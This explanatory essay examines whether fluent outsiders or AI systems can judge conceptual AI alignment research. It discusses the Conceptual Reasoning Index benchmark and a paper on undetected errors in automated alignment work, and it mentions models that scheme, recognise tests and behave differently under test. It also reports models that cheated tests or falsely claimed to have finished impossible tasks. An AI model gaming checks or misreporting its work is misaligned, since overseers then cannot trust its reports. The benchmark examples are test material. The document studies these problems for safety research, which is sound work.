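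This is good evidence that reflection is unreliable on large, contested questions, but weaker evidence that it is unreliable on smaller ones, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Carlsmith says that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as good work or a forceful objection, even when they disagree about the big questions. He gives no figures for this agreement, but researchers have since measured it for a set of conceptual arguments.

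A fluent outsider could probably learn to recognise what researchers in the field consider good work. That would be enough for some purposes, such as helping a company judge whether its AI's research is as good as a leading human's. But work can meet the field's standards and still reach a false conclusion, so an outsider with this skill could not necessarily establish that a model is safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic, has said that the effective altruism movement spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky considered both of them honest, yet said "people can't figure out who's right". Many of the people arguing had presumably become fluent in the subject without contributing to it. This doesn't show that fluency wasn't enough to judge the dispute, because researchers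 didn't settle it either, and some of those people may have been right.

Carlsmith is less pessimistic about automation than this may suggest. In 2025 he already thought that leading AI systems were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and he pointed out that people can give feedback on an argument without waiting for a laboratory experiment. But the comparison with undergraduates was his impression, and it relied on the kind of judgment whose reliability is in question.

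### Questions that may have no correct answer

A later essay in Carlsmith's series (2026) changes what some judges would have to look for. It discusses human-like philosophy, which means extending concepts to unfamiliar cases the way people do. Advanced AI systems will have to do a lot of this, and Carlsmith suggests there may be no objectively correct way to do some of it. People may still care a great deal about how it turns out.

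Manipulation is the essay's main example. An AI assistant might be able to predict which true statements, in which order, would lead a user to almost any opinion. If it chooses the order that leads to the opinion it has calculated to be correct, is it manipulating the user? Our concept of manipulation developed among people who couldn't influence each other so precisely. A judge would have to decide whether an answer extends the concept in a way that people would endorse, and different people might endorse different answers.

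Research experience seems less relevant here than in judging an experiment. Someone who designs tests of AI systems has no obvious authority on what other people mean by manipulation. Fluency in the field's talk could even be a disadvantage if researchers use the word more narrowly than everyone else. A company might learn more by asking a wide range of users, though they might not understand what the assistant was able to do.

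The essay also points out that only some conceptual research can be tested against outcomes. People can practise forecasting on events that have already happened, and can check arguments about the safety of a low-risk product by releasing it. Ethics never provides such feedback. Philosophers' opinions change over time, but that doesn't show that the new opinions are better.

Not everything depends on this. The essay argues that it takes no subtle philosophy to recognise the most dangerous behaviour, such as killing people or lying about one's goals, as bad. AI systems can also ask people about many difficult cases. Whether a new model is likely to escape its developers' control has a correct answer, even if nobody can look it up. For questions like that, the judge's reliability still matters more than whose concepts the judge shares.

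### Whether the categories matter

Carlsmith's division drew objections when he published it. One critic thought it understated how much normal science depends on conceptual thinking, and gave an example from neuroscience. Sources differ on how long certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, take to be reabsorbed after release. Some give about 1 millisecond and others about 10.

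Repeating the measurements wouldn't explain the difference, because each method would give the same number again. According to the critic, the shorter figure really measures how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between the cells. The people who reported that figure had assumed that reabsorption removed the chemical, when most of it drifts away. To explain the difference, somebody had to notice this unstated assumption. The critic expected that some alignment experiments also measure something other than what the researchers think.

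Carlsmith replied that scientists could probably test this explanation once somebody had proposed it, so the example still belongs to normal science. His classification seems right. But the critic's point matters for reviewers, who have to suspect the assumption before anyone has suggested a test. The neuroscientists made the mistake even though they had taken the measurement themselves. A fluent outsider who had heard specialists discuss the two figures might have been suspicious, but one who had heard only the usual explanation would probably have repeated it.

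Another critic called the three categories an unnecessary distraction and thought Carlsmith should have asked how easy it is to verify progress. This critic argued that some biologists can work out what is true from indirect hints, and then collect more and more direct evidence until the others have to accept the conclusion. Philosophers, on this account, have no such evidence to collect, so bad ideas survive, and people who hold them can rise in the profession and hire others like themselves. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but he wanted to explain why some work is easier to verify, and thought experiments and formal methods were among the main reasons.

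Ease of verification is the more useful distinction for choosing a judge, because it can vary between judges. A mathematician can easily verify some proofs that a fluent sociologist can't follow. A conceptual paper may also contain claims that anyone can check, such as what an earlier author said. But we still need Carlsmith's explanation to tell in which fields judges' mistakes will eventually be discovered.

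If the second critic is right, a company may have no way of identifying the excellent judges of alignment arguments, even if they exist. In biology, experimental results eventually show which people judged well, whether or not they did the experiments. Without such evidence, a company is likely to choose judges by reputation, and reputation in a conceptual field may depend on the same untested judgments.

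### Why reviewers may miss an AI system's errors

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, develops this worry at greater length. They imagine a series of increasingly capable AI systems, each of which helps to find out whether the next is safe. The research ends in an estimate of the probability that the next system isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). They argue that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if none of the AI systems doing the research are trying to sabotage it.

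Their argument depends on tasks they call fuzzy, which have no clear criteria for success. Some are easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though they would find it hard to write down the rules they use. Others are hard to supervise because human judgment is also "systematically flawed", so asking more people doesn't remove the error. One example is deciding what a set of honesty tests shows about a more capable model.

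Judges also have to combine evidence from different papers. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, all ten will be misleading only about once in ten million cases. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and all are misleading if it is false. If the assumption has a 10% chance of being false, there is at least a 10% chance that all ten papers are misleading. A judge could find no fault in any individual paper and still be far too confident that the model is safe.

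Bowkis and colleagues point out that human scientists have made large shared mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory. Physics could recover from its mistake, but in alignment a company might release a dangerous system before anyone discovered that its safety assessment was wrong.

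They give five reasons why errors in AI-produced research may be harder to spot than those in human research. The last column of the table is a guess, since nobody seems to have compared reviewers on these points.

| Reason | What could happen | Would research experience help a reviewer? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation pressure | Training rewards work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are ones people tend to miss | Probably not much, if researchers gave the approval |
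| Alien mistakes | An AI system makes errors that a person wouldn't | Sometimes, if the reviewer knows how the experiment works in detail |
| Correlated research | Systems with similar training make the same errors | A little, though a fluent reader might also notice shared assumptions |
| Research volume | There are too many papers, with too many connections, to review properly | Only by making each review quicker |
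| Arguments people can't follow | The work depends on concepts that no human reviewer understands | No |

Their example of an alien mistake is an AI system naming a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model taking it. The finished paper might not include the file name, but a reader who had built similar tests might think to ask for it.

The first reason also applies to people to some extent. For example, the hoaxers of 2017 and 2018 used referees' reports to learn what journals would accept. The effect might be much stronger for an AI system in training, which could receive far more feedback than the hoaxers did.

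Bowkis and colleagues argue for these five reasons but don't measure them, though they do cite measurements of misbehaviour. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. So AI systems sometimes misrepresent their work, but the testers could detect this because they knew the tasks were impossible. Nobody has yet shown that reviewers miss a larger share of errors in AI-written alignment research than in comparable human research.

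Bowkis and colleagues expect that in the later stages of automation, people will evaluate the results, set the general direction and allocate resources. They compare this role to that of a funding body assessing what a research grant has produced. The comparison may overstate how useful fluency is. Members of grant panels who couldn't follow a proposal often deferred to a colleague who could. If the only available specialist is another AI system with similar training, deferring to it may repeat the original mistake. A funder can also usually wait several years to see whether other researchers use the work, while a company with a new model may want an answer before releasing it.

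Developments may be more gradual than this suggests. *Alignment is not solved*, a blog post discussing Anthropic's alignment work, expects automated researchers to emerge through many small improvements to existing models, which would let people adjust their safeguards along the way. People might then discover some errors while the systems were still fairly weak. But this helps only with errors that appear in weak systems, and it is hard to know what will change as systems become more capable.

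### Whether checking is easier than producing

Hopes of automating research often rest on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. This is true of some tasks, such as splitting a very large number into its prime factors. Finding the factors can be extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can check them by multiplying. If alignment arguments were also easier to check than to produce, a fluent person who could never have written a good paper might still reliably recognise one.

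Carlsmith gives one reason to expect people to be adequate judges. Researchers have to evaluate their own work as they produce it, so anyone who believes that human researchers could solve the alignment problem on their own must also believe that they would recognise a solution. He adds that people often have good evidence that a colleague is sincerely trying to do good research, which helps them judge the colleague's work. They may not have such evidence about an AI system, so they would have to rely more on the work itself.

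The critic with the neuroscience example thought this optimism overlooked reviews that find nothing missing. If an AI reviewer names an important idea that a paper is missing, a person can usually check. But to check a claim that nothing is missing, the person would have to look for every idea the paper might have left out. The critic had already run into this problem when language models approved a theory without mentioning that it contained a basic confusion.

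The closure argument about philosophy goes too far when it equates fluency with the ability to contribute. But in conceptual alignment research, checking an argument overlaps with producing new work, as it did when Gettier tested the definition of knowledge as justified true belief and found a counterexample. Someone who knows only the familiar objections to an alignment argument will often stop looking for flaws too soon.

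Another participant in the discussion suggested a lower standard, under which AI systems would only have to be about as good as human researchers at raising important considerations. That standard would be reasonable for deciding whether an AI system can replace a human reviewer. But meeting it wouldn't establish that a powerful new model is safe, because human reviewers may not be good enough to judge that either.

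Persuasive but mistaken arguments are a further problem. In a separate exchange, a researcher who was generally optimistic about automating alignment research was less optimistic about automating philosophy, because it is often much harder to evaluate and may not always be easier to evaluate than to produce. The researcher could easily imagine an AI-written manifesto that was charismatic, persuasive and very hard to refute, but thought it harder to make false claims about mathematics or data equally convincing. Bowkis and colleagues do cite cases where AI systems wrote compelling but false proofs. Still, a mathematician who suspects a proof can look for the step that fails, and other mathematicians will normally agree once someone has found it.

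The person questioning the optimistic researcher said that AI systems trained to do philosophy might learn to do it well, clearly fail, or appear to do it well while misleading people with wrong arguments. If they clearly failed, the company would at least know it needed another plan. If they only appeared to succeed, fluent outsiders and experienced researchers might both be satisfied.

Carlsmith suggests studying how AI systems generalise from easy problems to harder ones that people can still evaluate, and using the results to predict their performance on problems that people can't. One reader objected that a system could pass these tests having only learned to produce work that looks good to people, because on easier problems such work usually is good. Its work might look good without being good only on the hardest problems, where nobody could tell.

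A little evidence suggests that AI systems imitate the presentation of research better than its substance. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares the systems' choices with those in papers by human researchers. When the systems proposed ideas after reading the literature, they fully matched 24% of the checklist items about the research problem, but only 5% of those about the gap in earlier work, the motivation or the method. They came closer to the human papers when given findings to write up, especially in framing the research and arguing for its conclusions. This comparison measures similarity, not quality, and an idea that differs from the human one may be better. But a reviewer who judged a paper by how well it was framed and argued would be relying on what these systems already do most like people.

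### What a fluent outsider could judge

To see where research experience might matter, consider a simple version of the company's argument about its new model:

1. The new model has passed the company's honesty tests.
2. A model that passes these tests is honest in situations like those in the tests.
3. People will use the new model in situations like those in the tests.
4. Therefore the new model will be honest with its users.

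The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument can fail only if a premise is false. A fluent outsider would probably object to the second premise straight away, because the model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently at other times. Alignment researchers often discuss this possibility, and people can understand it without having built a test.

A researcher might be better than a fluent person at finding faults in how the company ran the tests. For example, its engineers may have kept adjusting the training until the model passed, so that the results mainly show that it learned to pass. The fluent person may know about this danger in general, but someone who has run such tests is more likely to know which records to ask for. Neither would probably question an assumption that the whole field shares without noticing.

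To judge whether the argument matters, a person has to know what evidence the company already has. If it has strong evidence that the model can recognise tests, another argument that the model might be able to adds almost nothing. A fluent outsider should be good at noticing this. The importance of a whole line of research is harder to judge, because alignment researchers themselves disagree so much. Carlsmith reports that some people think conceptual alignment research is basically the only kind that matters, while others think it is basically irrelevant. An outsider who spent ten years talking to one of these groups would probably absorb its opinion, and someone who did research alongside that group might too.

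The hardest judgment for both is probably whether a line of work is promising. *Alignment is not solved* concedes that progress might come to depend on research taste, the ability to choose good problems and approaches, which people don't know how to evaluate reliably. It suggests training AI systems on examples of good taste, or letting them try many approaches. The examples would presumably have to come from researchers whose taste nobody has measured. Bowkis and colleagues also count choosing between research directions as an important task that is hard to supervise.

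The ideas from Anthropic's 28 researchers provide some evidence here, because the results could be measured on benchmarks. Starting from these ideas didn't help Claude, which suggests that the researchers' experience gave them little advantage in choosing methods for those problems. The study included no fluent non-researchers, so it doesn't show how their ideas would have compared. It also doesn't show whether experience helps people choose among arguments that no benchmark can score.

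Two proposed experiments would come closer to measuring the difference between fluent outsiders and researchers. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in conceptual work, finding people who don't notice them at first, and testing whether help from AI improves their judgment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge easily and non-experts can't, and treating the experts' verdicts as the standard. Both proposals are meant to test ways of helping weaker judges, but the same materials could show how much better researchers do than fluent outsiders without help.

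People can plant only mistakes they have thought of, so a test with planted mistakes might make reviewers look better prepared for an AI system's mistakes than they are. A test that uses the experts' verdict as its standard can't detect the experts' own mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues also propose using completed research whose results are too recent for the AI system to have learned in training, which would let a test expose the experts' mistakes too. That works only where the research has produced an answer people can trust, and a disputed alignment argument may not have one yet.

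## A benchmark that scores judgments of arguments

Carlsmith's impression was that analytic philosophers agree fairly well on which objections are good, even when they disagree about the conclusion. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a test of language models on a similar idea and published it with Anthropic in August 2026. The test, called the Conceptual Reasoning Index, measures how well models reason about conceptual questions, such as those in philosophy and alignment research (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, 2026).

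| Part | Weight | What a model does | What its answers have to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) | 60% | Rates objections to a claim or argument | Human researchers' ratings |
| ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) | 20% | Gives probabilities or preferences on related questions | Each other |
| DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) | 20% | Answers multiple-choice questions about decisions | Answers that two specialists agreed on |

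None of the three parts requires a model to write a good argument. LMCA matters most here because it tests judgment of arguments directly. It has 560 position texts on subjects such as AI risk, decision theory and philosophy, and 1,461 counterarguments to them. Emery Cooper, a researcher at Redwood, rated all but 16 of the counterarguments, and her colleague Caspar Oesterheld rated the rest. Other researchers rated some of the counterarguments again, for a total of 2,140 ratings.

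*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), which describes an earlier release, argues that people can judge arguments more easily than conclusions, especially when they know the context. For example, nobody can prove that utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce as much well-being as possible, is true or false. But its supporters and opponents can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of well-being hardly matters if the theory is defended only for finite cases.

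### Rating one objection

LMCA's raters give each counterargument seven scores from 0 to 1. To see how the scores work, take an invented position:

*Fluent outsiders should referee philosophy papers. In a trial, they found as many planted mistakes as philosophers did, so they are equally good referees.*

And an invented objection to it:

*A referee also has to judge whether a paper matters, and the trial didn't test that.*

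| Score | What it measures | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1 | The trial is the only reason given for calling outsiders equally good referees |
| Strength | How far the objection refutes those claims | 0.5 | The trial is still evidence that outsiders can find mistakes |
| Correctness | How much of the objection is true | 1 | Referees do judge importance, and the trial covered only mistakes |
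| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can tell what it means | 1 | It has one plain meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing | 0 | Both halves of the sentence are needed |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one problem | 1 | It raises only one |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0.5 | It is a serious problem for the position, but not a refutation |

Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position's support that the objection removes, which here is 1 × 0.5, or half. Raters start from this product when choosing the overall score, then adjust for things like insight and errors. Someone else might reasonably give this objection 0.3 or 0.7 for strength. Cooper and colleagues found scores in the middle of the range harder to settle than scores near 0 or 1.

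If the objection had instead been that most philosophers doubt outsiders can referee, its strength would be 0, because the rubric gives no credit for appeals to authority. Raters also don't see where an objection came from, though they can often tell when a language model wrote it. LMCA is therefore meant to exclude the domain-specific discrimination that helped Collins predict how physicists would treat John Clapham's paper. Knowing whom the field takes seriously shouldn't raise a judge's score, unless the raters' own opinions depend on it.

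One of LMCA's real examples shows how a familiar objection can mislead a judge. In the position text, a moral conclusion is supposed to follow from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The familiar objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought".

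Philosophers often raise this objection to such arguments, but it fails here because the first premise only reports what somebody believes. The three people who rated the objection gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave it 0.9 and said it had exposed "a well-known fallacy". A better objection is that the second premise isn't purely factual, because Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs can't all be true unless people really ought to do what she believes they ought to do. The raters gave this objection between 0.95 and 1.

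A fluent outsider might make the same mistake as the model because they have heard philosophers raise the objection many times. But correcting the mistake only takes rereading the premise carefully, and it isn't obvious that someone needs to have published philosophy to do that.

### How closely the raters agreed

To find out how much the ratings depend on the rater, Cooper and colleagues had four to six people independently rate about 50 counterarguments. The raters then discussed them for seven to eight hours in total. They could change a rating if someone pointed out something they had missed, but were told not to change it merely because others disagreed.

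Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement as a weighted average of the differences between two raters' scores, in which the overall score counts for half. Individual raters differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. GPT-5, the best model they had tested, differed by 0.17.

This comparison favours the human raters, because their own ratings helped to set the average and GPT-5's did not. Oesterheld and Cooper's separate ratings of 209 counterarguments avoid the problem. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.14 on average, and GPT-5's by 0.21. Oesterheld therefore still matched Cooper's judgment more closely than GPT-5 did, though the two colleagues know each other much better than two randomly chosen philosophers would.

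Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read the text differently or had different views about how much detail an objection needs. In one case, raters with opposite views about an objection's conclusion still largely agreed on how strong the objection was. This supports the idea that people can judge an argument without first settling the question it is about.

Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was over an objection to a text's claim that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only interference by others can. The objection compared someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Neither can walk, so it seems odd to say that only the second person is unfree to walk. Cooper gave this objection 0.35 overall, while three other raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. They differed over how convincing they found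 the example, which rereading the text could not settle.

Cooper's rating was the outlier in this case. Hers is the only rating for more than half of the counterarguments in LMCA, and nobody knows how many of those ratings other researchers would dispute.

### Why a perfect judge would score about 85

A model's LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the human raters' average, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes the results. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. A model that rated every objection too high by the same amount would lose no points, just as Collins marked severely but still separated the specialists from everyone else.

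Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that a perfect judge would score about 85. It couldn't match the human ratings exactly because they contain some random error, which it wouldn't reproduce. A rater may be tired, misread a sentence, or hesitate between 0.4 and 0.6 and pick one.

In the simplest model, each rating is the objection's real quality plus an unrelated error. A perfect judge's correlation with the ratings is then

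r = √(variation in quality ÷ total variation in ratings).

If r is 0.85, the fraction inside the square root is 0.85², or about 0.72. Quality would account for about 72% of the variation in the ratings, and error for the other 28%.

This estimate only counts errors that make raters disagree. Suppose all of them overrate objections that use vivid examples. They would still agree, so the estimated ceiling would stay at 85, but a judge who rated those objections correctly would score below that. A model that had learned to make the same error as the raters could outscore a perfect judge, and could even exceed 85 if it also learned Cooper's personal habits.

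### Consistent answers and correct answers

ACCoRD needs no human ratings, because it checks whether a model's answers fit together. Let A be the claim that some of today's AI systems are conscious, and B the claim that it is wrong to delete a conscious AI system. The test asks one copy of the model for the probability of A, and another copy for the probability that A and B are both true. If they are both true, then A is true, so

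P(A) ≥ P(A and B).

A model that answers 20% for A and 30% for both has made a mistake, even though nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious. The second answer should be no higher than the first, but it is 10 percentage points higher, so at least one of them must be off by 5 points or more.

Passing the test shows much less. Perfect judgment requires consistency, but a model can be consistent and still judge badly. A model that answers 90% for A and 60% for both is consistent, and so is one that answers 10% and 5%, but they can't both be right about A.

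A good judge can also make occasional mistakes, and being less consistent on one kind of question doesn't always make a judge worse overall. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) compares the probabilities that language models assign to related statements. Larger models are sometimes inconsistent more often than smaller ones, for instance by giving a specific claim a higher probability than a broader claim that follows from it. The paper warns against concluding from this that larger models reason worse in general.

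Language models wrote nearly 14,000 of ACCoRD's consistency tests, which fall into 18 types. The index uses only the 567 that Cooper and colleagues checked and approved.

### The scores in August 2026

DTBench is closer to an ordinary exam. Its 407 scored questions concern situations in which someone can predict a decision-maker's choice, as in Newcomb's problem, or in which the decision-maker interacts with copies of itself. Oesterheld wrote most of them and Cooper checked every answer. Philosophers who disagree about what a person should do in such a situation may still agree on what a particular theory recommends. DTBench has another 130 questions about what a model itself would favour. These don't count towards the score, and Epoch AI notes that they have no objectively correct answers.

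Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the scored questions correctly, compared with 40% expected from random guessing. DTBench therefore no longer distinguishes the best models very well, though it may still be useful for testing people.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the whole index as of 10 August 2026, with 73.6 out of 100. The 95% confidence interval is 2.1 points either way. Cooper and colleagues put the ceiling at around 91, which follows from a ceiling of 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two parts:

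0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

We can't tell from the index total how well Opus 5 judges arguments. If it did about as well as Fable 5 on DTBench, it got roughly 19 points from that part and the remaining 54 from the other two. It would then need only 57 on LMCA to reach its total if it were perfectly consistent on ACCoRD, but much more if its consistency were poor. The LMCA score is more informative than the total about who can judge research.

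The best scores on LMCA and ACCoRD were still well below their ceilings. But scores on the index had risen fairly steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start reaching LMCA's ceiling around August 2027. After that, LMCA couldn't measure whether a model judged arguments better than its raters, because every disagreement with them would still lower the model's score.

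### What agreement with the raters shows

A model with a high LMCA score is good at recognising which objections the raters would consider strong. Refereeing is usually harder because it requires thinking of the objection first, as Gettier did. LMCA can also test this ability by having one model write a new objection and another rate it, but the index doesn't include the results. LMCA also doesn't measure whether a line of research is important or promising, since centrality concerns only how much a claim matters to one position.

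Even for rating objections, a model could score highly for two reasons. The raters may be good at recognising sound arguments, and the model may have the same ability. Or the raters may share a way of thinking from working in the same small community, and the model may have learned to imitate it. Cooper, Oesterheld and two of the other raters work together at Redwood, do the kind of research they are rating, and have spent hours discussing how to rate it. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

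The Aunt Dahlia example supports the first explanation, because anyone can check why one objection fails and the other succeeds. The disagreement about freedom shows why the second explanation is still possible. If Cooper had shared her colleagues' reaction to the example, nobody would have noticed that the rating depended on that reaction.

A training experiment gives more evidence, though it fits both explanations. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small language model, on a few hundred of the human ratings and tested it on objections it hadn't seen. Training closed about half the gap between the small model and Claude Opus 4.8.

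Most of the improvement came from recognising bad objections. In one set of test objections, the untrained model scored 29% of the very weak ones written by language models at least 0.9, along with 10% of the very weak ones written by people. After training, it scored none of them that high. The untrained model may have mistaken a confident, fluent style for a good argument. But the dataset's builders chose the machine-written objections partly because they were difficult for AI judges, so they aren't a representative sample of what language models write.

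The improvement remained when the researchers reworded the objections, so the model hadn't just memorised phrases. But a reworded objection makes the same argument, so the model could still have learned to favour whatever Cooper overrates in an argument. A more informative test would compare the trained model's ratings with those of philosophers who have never worked with Redwood. If training on Cooper's ratings also brought the model's ratings closer to theirs, it must have learned something more general than her taste.

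Other researchers have begun to use the ratings as a standard. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) compares models' ratings of 747 objections with those of a single reference rater. This is a practical way to check whether training has changed a model's answers, but it can't show which is right when the model and the rater disagree.

### Giving the same objections to fluent outsiders

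The index compares models with people who contribute to the field. Researchers could also give the same objections to people who are fluent in the field but have never contributed to it. This would test directly whether they judge arguments differently from contributors. Suitable participants might include grant officers, editors and journalists who have spent years talking to alignment researchers or philosophers. LMCA isn't public, so few of them would have seen the ratings.

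The researchers running the study would have to measure fluency before collecting any ratings. They would also need three comparison groups: contributors from Redwood's community who hadn't rated LMCA before, contributors with no connection to that community, such as philosophers, and educated people who know little about the field. Everyone would learn the rubric from examples on unrelated subjects, because if they practised on LMCA's ratings, they might learn the raters' preferences, as the small language model may have done.

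Rating a short text and an objection to it takes 5 to 15 minutes, so rating 50 pairs would take each person between 4 and 13 hours. Fifty pairs are enough to compare groups but not to judge individuals, because someone whose true correlation with the raters was 0.80 could easily get anything from 0.67 to 0.88. The study would need perhaps twenty people in each group.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
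|---|---|
| Fluent outsiders and both groups of contributors match the raters well, and novices don't | Fluency is enough for rating objections that somebody else has found |
| Both groups of contributors match the raters well, and fluent outsiders don't | Doing the work teaches people something that conversation doesn't |
| Fluent outsiders and contributors from Redwood's community match the raters well, and contributors from elsewhere don't | The ratings partly reflect the community's taste, which outsiders can pick up by talking to its members |
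| Novices match the raters as well as everyone else does | Careful reading is enough, and neither fluency nor practice adds much |
| Only contributors from Redwood's community match the raters well | The ratings depend on something that people learn by working in that community, which may be skill or shared habits |

The third result would be a problem for anyone who chooses referees by how closely they agree with experts. Fluent outsiders would look like excellent judges only because they had spent time with the people whose ratings set the standard. Outsiders who had learned the field's language from a different group might score much worse even if their judgment were just as sound.

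The first result would reflect better on fluent outsiders, but all the groups could still be wrong in the same way, so some of the objections should contain errors that a proof or calculation can expose. Participants could also answer some of DTBench's scored questions, which have correct answers. If fluent outsiders matched the raters on disputed arguments but did much worse than contributors on these questions, they would probably have learned which objections people like but not how to work out whether an objection succeeds.
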